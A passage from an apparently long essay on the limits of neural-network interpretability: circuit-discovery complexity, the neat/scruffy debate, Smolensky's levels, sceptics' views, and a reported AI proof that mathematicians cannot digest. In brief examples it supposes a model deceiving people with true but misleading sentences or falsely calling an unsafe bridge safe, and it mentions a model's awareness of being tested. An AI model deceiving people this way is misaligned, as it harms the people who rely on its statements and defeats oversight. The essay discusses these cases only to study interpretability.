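Researchers may be stuck on such networks because they haven't yet found the right idea, or because the task is hard for any method. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) investigated the second possibility for the related task of finding circuits. They studied ordinary layered networks, which also form part of every transformer.

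Suppose a researcher wants a circuit of at most a given size, say 50 neurons, that gives the same answer as the whole network on one particular input. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, which nearly all computer scientists believe is false, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. The problem remains hard for networks with few layers, and even if the researcher accepts a circuit slightly larger than the smallest. Similar results hold for finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the answer, or a small set that changes it when their activations are replaced with those from another input.

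The problem is even harder if the circuit must agree with the network on every possible input. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain why a circuit can look faithful on the data researchers used to find it and then fail on other data.

Some less demanding problems are easy, such as finding neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another. It is also easy to find a working circuit and one neuron it can't do without. This can be done by removing the network's neurons one at a time, in any order. The whole network gives the right answer and an empty one presumably doesn't, so at some step the answer must become wrong. The neurons present just before that step form a working circuit, and the neuron removed at that step is indispensable to it. With 1,000 neurons this takes at most 1,000 runs, even though there are about 10³⁰¹ possible sets of neurons.

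The resulting circuit may contain hundreds of neurons that do nothing useful, and removing parts in a different order may produce a different circuit. A popular automatic method also removes components one at a time, restoring any whose removal does more than a little harm. Adolfi and colleagues think the method's mixed record makes sense if it is solving the easier problem.

None of this proves that circuits are hard to find in the networks that training produces. NP-completeness means that no fast method works on every network, and the proofs use networks constructed to be hard. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying properties of networks with rectifiers is also NP-complete. One of the competition's tasks uses this result to encode logic puzzles as networks, but α,β-CROWN and three other tools solved all 100 of them.

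Trained networks could have some regularity that makes their circuits easier to find than in the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues accept this in principle but say the evidence so far is against it, since existing methods often disagree with one another and return circuits that aren't faithful. But that evidence depends on the methods available, and newer ones are appearing. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method whose computation grows with roughly the square of the number of places in the model that a researcher wants to connect. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is an attempt to find circuits automatically and with provable guarantees. Verification would also have looked discouraging in 2017, when some checks of a 300-unit network ran for days, but α,β-CROWN now completes many of the same checks in about two seconds.

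## Whether mathematics alone is enough

As verifiers and estimates improve, mathematicians will be able to prove more about trained networks, but even a large number of theorems might not explain them. Researchers were debating a version of this problem long before large networks existed.

### Neats and scruffies

In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers sorted one another into "neats", who wanted orderly systems built on general principles, and "scruffies", who expected intelligence to need many untidy, special-purpose mechanisms. As Sloman remembers it, people at Stanford mostly relied on logic and theorem provers. At MIT, Marvin Minsky, Seymour Papert and their colleagues thought clean, general methods could not work.

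Sloman debated the matter with Alan Bundy, a specialist in automated reasoning, at a conference in 1989. Tiles, McKee and Dean (1990) printed the debate in the proceedings, *Evolving knowledge in natural science and artificial intelligence*. Bundy was the more optimistic of the two about neatness. Sloman wished for neat systems too, but in 1996 he wrote that there is a neat theory of why working intelligent systems must be scruffy. He gave three reasons:

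- Finding every contradiction in a large store of information takes too much computing.
- Errors are inevitable, because the world is complicated and changes, and a system perceives only part of it.
- Once a system discovers an error, working out exactly what to undo also takes too much computing.

The first is easy to believe, since checking a hundred interlocking yes-or-no statements by trying every combination would take about 10³⁰ trials. The third arises because a system that needs to be fast stores its conclusions instead of working them out again. If a robot wrongly concludes that a door is locked and stores several routes around it, correcting the belief about the door doesn't change the stored routes. Sloman thought such mess would grow throughout a lifetime. He suggested that this is one reason people aren't immortal, since starting again with a fairly clean copy is easier than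 patching the old one.

A trained network's weights stay fixed in use, so it doesn't accumulate mess in quite this way. But developers who edit a network run into Sloman's third problem. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still fail to place it in France.

Sloman remarked in passing that tidy mathematics had led to untidy networks. He called this a strange twist, because it had been natural to expect neat methods to produce neat systems.

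In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) criticised both the researchers who built networks and those who worked with logic and symbols. He thought both groups wanted to explain intelligence as physicists explain matter, with as few assumptions as possible, and that they should follow biology instead. A brain relies on thousands of specialised subsystems that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so he saw no hope of explaining it with a few principles.

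Minsky considered purely numerical networks inherently poor at reasoning, but systems built on such networks now solve famous problems in mathematics. His point about explanation doesn't depend on that claim, because a network may have learned the specialised machinery that he wanted engineers to combine. Biology also shows the limits of compact theories, since nobody has deduced the anatomy of a kidney from natural selection.

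### Exact laws below the level of concepts

Paul Smolensky thought that networks obey exact laws, but that these laws are not in terms people ordinarily use. His *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) distinguishes two levels of description. The conceptual level uses the concepts that people consciously apply to a task, such as the words "go" and "went". The subconceptual level uses the activations of individual units. In a network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained to form the past tense of English verbs, these units stood for fine details of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", and the word "go" was a pattern across many of them.

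According to Smolensky's hypothesis, a complete, formal and precise description of such a system is generally feasible only at the subconceptual level. A description in terms of concepts will be incomplete, qualitative or approximate.

This is because single units interact in simple ways and patterns do not. Suppose a unit receives 0.8 from pattern A and −0.5 from pattern B. If a and b measure how strongly each pattern is present, the unit's activation is exactly r(0.8a − 0.5b), where r is the rectifier, which replaces negative values with zero. The effect of B therefore depends on A. When A is fully present, adding B at full strength lowers the activation by 0.5, from 0.8 to 0.3, and adding B at double strength lowers it by 0.8, not by 1. When A is absent, B has no effect because the activation is already zero. A law about patterns, such as "B lowers the activation by 0.5", would have to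 list these exceptions, and the list soon becomes unmanageable in a network with thousands of units, each with its own threshold.

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, were not persuaded by the appeal to subconceptual features. Psychologists had long used such features, in phonetics for instance, so their existence could not settle what kind of machine the mind is. The phonetics example also weakens the link between being subconceptual and being nameless, since phoneticians use the word "backness" even though most English speakers have no use for it. The past-tense network had inputs for such features because its designers borrowed them from linguists, but nobody chooses the features of a hidden layer that way.

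John McCarthy, who did much to found AI on logic, was more open to the subconceptual level. In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987), he considered it worth exploring, but thought it even more worthwhile to explore whether the symbolic level can stand on its own.

Smolensky also assumed that each unit takes part in many patterns. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main role, that assumption fails for many current models, but laws stated in terms of those roles could still be approximate. Either way, somebody has to work out which activations correspond to which concepts. Smolensky admitted in 1988 that there was no systematic or general answer to this, and he called finding one a principal task for his approach.

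### From a theorem to a designer's question

This missing correspondence is the basis of an argument against relying on mathematics alone:

1. A designer's questions are about things like pedestrians, deception and polite replies.
2. A theorem about a trained network is about numbers, namely its weights, activations, inputs and outputs.
3. The theorem answers the designer's question only if somebody has defined the terms of the question as conditions on those numbers.
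4. Mathematicians can derive the consequences of a definition, but they can't derive that it captures what the designer meant.
5. Therefore mathematics alone doesn't answer the designer's question.

The definition is trivial for the hall light, because "up" is 1 and "down" is 0, but the specification gap prevents such a definition for photographs of pedestrians.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Suppose an engineer defines deception as writing a sentence while an internal detector for "this is false" is on, and a mathematician proves that the model never does this for any prompt below a certain length. Even if the proof is flawless, the model could still mislead people with true sentences that leave out what matters, or the detector might respond to "people dispute this" instead of "this is false". Checking the proof would not uncover either problem, so somebody has to think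 about what people mean by deception and study how the model behaves.

The conclusion is fairly modest. It leaves room for theorems to do most of the work once the definitions are in place.

### The case of temperature

Physicists have connected a theory of very many particles to an everyday word at least once, when they explained temperature, and the way they did it is a useful test of the argument. Treat a thin gas as N tiny balls that bounce off the walls of a container. Newton's laws then give a relation between its pressure P and its volume V:

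PV = ⅔ · N · (average energy of motion per atom)

No term in this equation refers to heat. Separately, experimenters with thermometers had found a law that in modern notation reads

PV = NkT

where T is the temperature above absolute zero and k is a constant. The left-hand sides are the same, so the right-hand sides must be equal, and

average energy of motion per atom = (3/2) · kT

So the temperature of a gas measures how energetically its atoms move. The first equation comes from mechanics. The second depended on thermometers, which people built because they could already feel that some things are hotter than others. A physicist with only the first equation could have calculated the atoms' average energy but would have had no reason to call it temperature. This is what the fourth premise would lead us to expect.

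Physicists could have discovered temperature by calculation alone. If two boxes of the same gas, one with 300 atoms and one with 100, exchange energy at random, the larger box will most likely end up with about three quarters of the energy, which makes the average per atom about the same in both. A mathematician who had never felt heat could notice that this average evens out whenever two gases exchange energy, decide that it was important and name it. But they would not learn from the calculation that a high value feels hot.

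Temperature was also an unusually easy case because experimenters could measure it in any gas with a thermometer, whereas no comparable instrument exists for measuring deception in neural networks.

### Three replies

Someone who wants only correct answers may see no need for names, since a mechanistic estimate could give the right failure rate without naming anything. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, takes a similar view of mathematics itself in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He argues that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood, and that understanding is in some sense a luxury. Finding longitude once took enormous effort and skill, but today anyone can read their position from a satellite receiver without knowing how it works.

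This is a good reply for the network's internal parts, because nobody needs a name for a hidden unit to learn how often the output is wrong. But somebody still has to define "wrong", and for some questions a definition in terms of inputs and outputs won't be enough. If a model writes that an unsafe bridge is safe, the sentence is the same whether the model was mistaken or lying. Any definition that separates the two has to refer to something inside the model.

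A more ambitious reply is that the analysis itself may produce the concepts. Two examples are the average energy in the two boxes and the second-strongest mode of the deep linear network, which turned out to separate animals from plants. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hopes for something similar in biology. Networks have become much better at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but he says that the patterns they find are often hard to understand and that recent papers show interpretability can help.

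Such an analysis brings out the strongest distinctions in the data, but the designer may care about a different one. Minsky observed that two armchairs of identical shape are equivalent to someone who wants to sit down, but may be very different in weight or cost. Whether things count as similar depends on the purpose. In a network trained on descriptions of plants, the strongest pattern might separate trees from herbs, while a forager needs to separate edible plants from poisonous ones, which can look very similar. That distinction might be the twentieth-strongest pattern, and only a person who already had it in mind would pick it out.

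The remaining reply is that empirical study can supply the missing definitions. Cammarata arrived at his V shape by looking at pictures, and other researchers test their labels by predicting what a neuron will do. This reply seems right, but it means that mathematics alone is not enough. A theorem about pedestrians is then only as certain as the observations behind the definition of a pedestrian.

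Suppose a verifier proves that a car brakes whenever a particular detector in its network is on. If the detector misses one pedestrian in a thousand, the car may fail to brake for that pedestrian even though the proof is correct. Engineers have to test the detector to find out how often it misses, so they again rely on the 3/n rule and its assumption that test conditions resemble those on the road.

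Yarkoni, in *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?*, finds it surprising that people who know an enormous amount about networks so often say they don't understand what networks learn. He recommends studying architectures and algorithms, and mostly leaving aside the question of what information a network contains. That is reasonable advice for people who want to build better networks, but it doesn't help a regulator who has to approve a particular one.

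### Doubts that a short account exists

Empirical study can find a short account of a network only if one exists. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that one does. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to compress the model by at least a billion to one. If that were possible, they argue, engineers could probably have made the model itself far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether a picture contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago.

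Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument, like Lillicrap and Kording's, leaves room for a short answer to one question, such as how Llama 3.1 8B adds months. Their point about exceptions is stronger. A compressed account loses the rare cases that no simple rule covers, and these are often the dangerous ones. They cite the psychologist Bob Rehder's warning that explaining things leads people to look for general patterns and so overlook exceptions.

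Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to interpretability's poor track record. In 2020, researchers found that a method for highlighting the important parts of a picture gave almost the same results after they randomized some of the network's layers. In 2021, others found that a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence in one dataset and a different kind in another. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". That judgment was harsh in May 2025, and it is harder to defend now, given what Anthropic learned later that year by suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested.

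They propose working from the top down, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without following every molecule. They favour representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and which Hendrycks helped to develop. This may well be more practical, but the bridging argument still applies. Somebody has to decide which examples are honest before anyone can find a pattern for honesty, just as meteorologists had words for wind and rain before they had any theory of the atmosphere.

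*The limited upside of interpretability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a perfect reading of an advanced AI's internals might not reliably improve on trying it out. The reason is that an advanced AI interacting with its surroundings is plausibly computationally irreducible, meaning that no calculation predicts what it will do faster than running it. According to the post, coarser models might still make sound predictions about unfamiliar situations, but only limited ones. Irreducibility also leaves some predictions easy. Anyone can predict that a chess program will beat a beginner, even though forecasting its individual moves takes about as much work as the program does.

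In an October 2024 talk for the Future of Life Institute, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio said that, for fundamental reasons, he didn't expect people ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks, according to the Spanish technology site Xataka. He thought they might still get some interesting clues. He put his hope in building AI systems whose process for reaching answers can be separated into parts that people can interpret, rather than in explaining existing systems.

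### Intelligible to whom

Some of this disagreement is about the word "explanation". In *Do We Really Want Explainable AI?*, Lee accepts that billions of arithmetic steps explain a network's output in a formal sense, but says that no person would find this explanation satisfactory.

Philosophers disagree about whether a model can explain something when people barely understand the model. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, by Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, discusses deep networks as models of how the brain sees and cites philosophers on both sides. If a model can explain without being well understood, a network's weights may already be an explanation of the network. If explanation depends on understanding, it has to suit a particular audience, and no theorem could settle whether it does.

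Colaço and colleagues also distinguish between the model itself and the mapping from the model to whatever it represents, either of which may be hard to understand. A scientist might follow every step inside a network and still not know how its activations correspond to the firing of brain cells. Researchers usually connect the two by statistical fitting. The bridging argument concerns the same kind of mapping, from activations to a designer's concepts, and understanding the network's mathematics better needn't make that mapping any clearer.

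They are more hopeful than the sceptics about the long run, because what people find intelligible changes. An idea that baffles one generation can become the basis of the next generation's science. Many of Newton's contemporaries, for example, found a force that acts across empty space unintelligible. People who work with networks every day will probably also find them less mysterious than outsiders do. But familiarity has limits. Colaço and colleagues quote the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who wrote in 2015 that researchers must try to understand how networks transform their representations, but should be ready for mechanisms with no concise mathematical description.

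### A proof that nobody has digested

The bridging argument is about definitions, but recent events in mathematics suggest that even with the right definitions, a proof need not bring understanding. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing fluids. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026), thousands of AI agents had worked on it in parallel for 88 hours. The resulting paper is 166 pages long and, as Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* reports, contains little of the explanation that mathematicians normally give.

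Three days later, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They wrote that solving problems is only a tool and proxy for the real goal of conceptual understanding. Traditionally, a solution to a famous problem signaled new insight, and other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying it until students could learn it from a textbook. The signatories fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false verdicts from AI will displace this work. One of them, Hugo Duminil-Copin, compares receiving such verdicts to being dropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing there.

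In 1994, the mathematician William Thurston wrote of his profession, "What we are producing is human understanding" (quoted in Collas 2026).

Mathematicians posed the Navier–Stokes problem in their own terms and can check the answer, but many of them don't understand *why* it is true. Missing definitions don't explain this difficulty. A theorem about a network's weights could leave its readers in the same position, even if every word in it meant exactly what the designer intended.

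Other mathematicians think the declaration goes too far. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those, himself included, who are drawn more to the problems and value understanding as a means to solving them. His research group in Cambridge had been trying to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it. Language models learned to prove such theorems without the group's insights. He still thinks it is worth understanding how people find proofs, even if they can use the models as black boxes.

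Nguyen thinks proofs that exceed what one person can absorb are nothing new. The classification of finite simple groups took decades and thousands of pages, and mathematicians use it anyway. He expects whole communities to work on interpreting what AI produces, and thinks this will force them to decide what is worth understanding. Proofs and Prompts published a reply by Levent Doğan alongside Nguyen's. Doğan agrees that understanding is the aim, but questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving things without also becoming good at explaining them. If his doubt is justified, AI might also be able to explain its proofs about networks.

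How much it matters that nobody understands a proof depends on what the proof is for. An airline that wants to know whether a network can ever issue a particular wrong command can use a correct proof that nobody understands. Understanding matters more to a developer who is about to fine-tune the network. The Navier–Stokes equations will stay the same while mathematicians work to understand the solution, but fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so the old proof no longer applies. A developer who understood why the proof worked could judge whether the change was likely to break it, but otherwise would have to run the verifier again.
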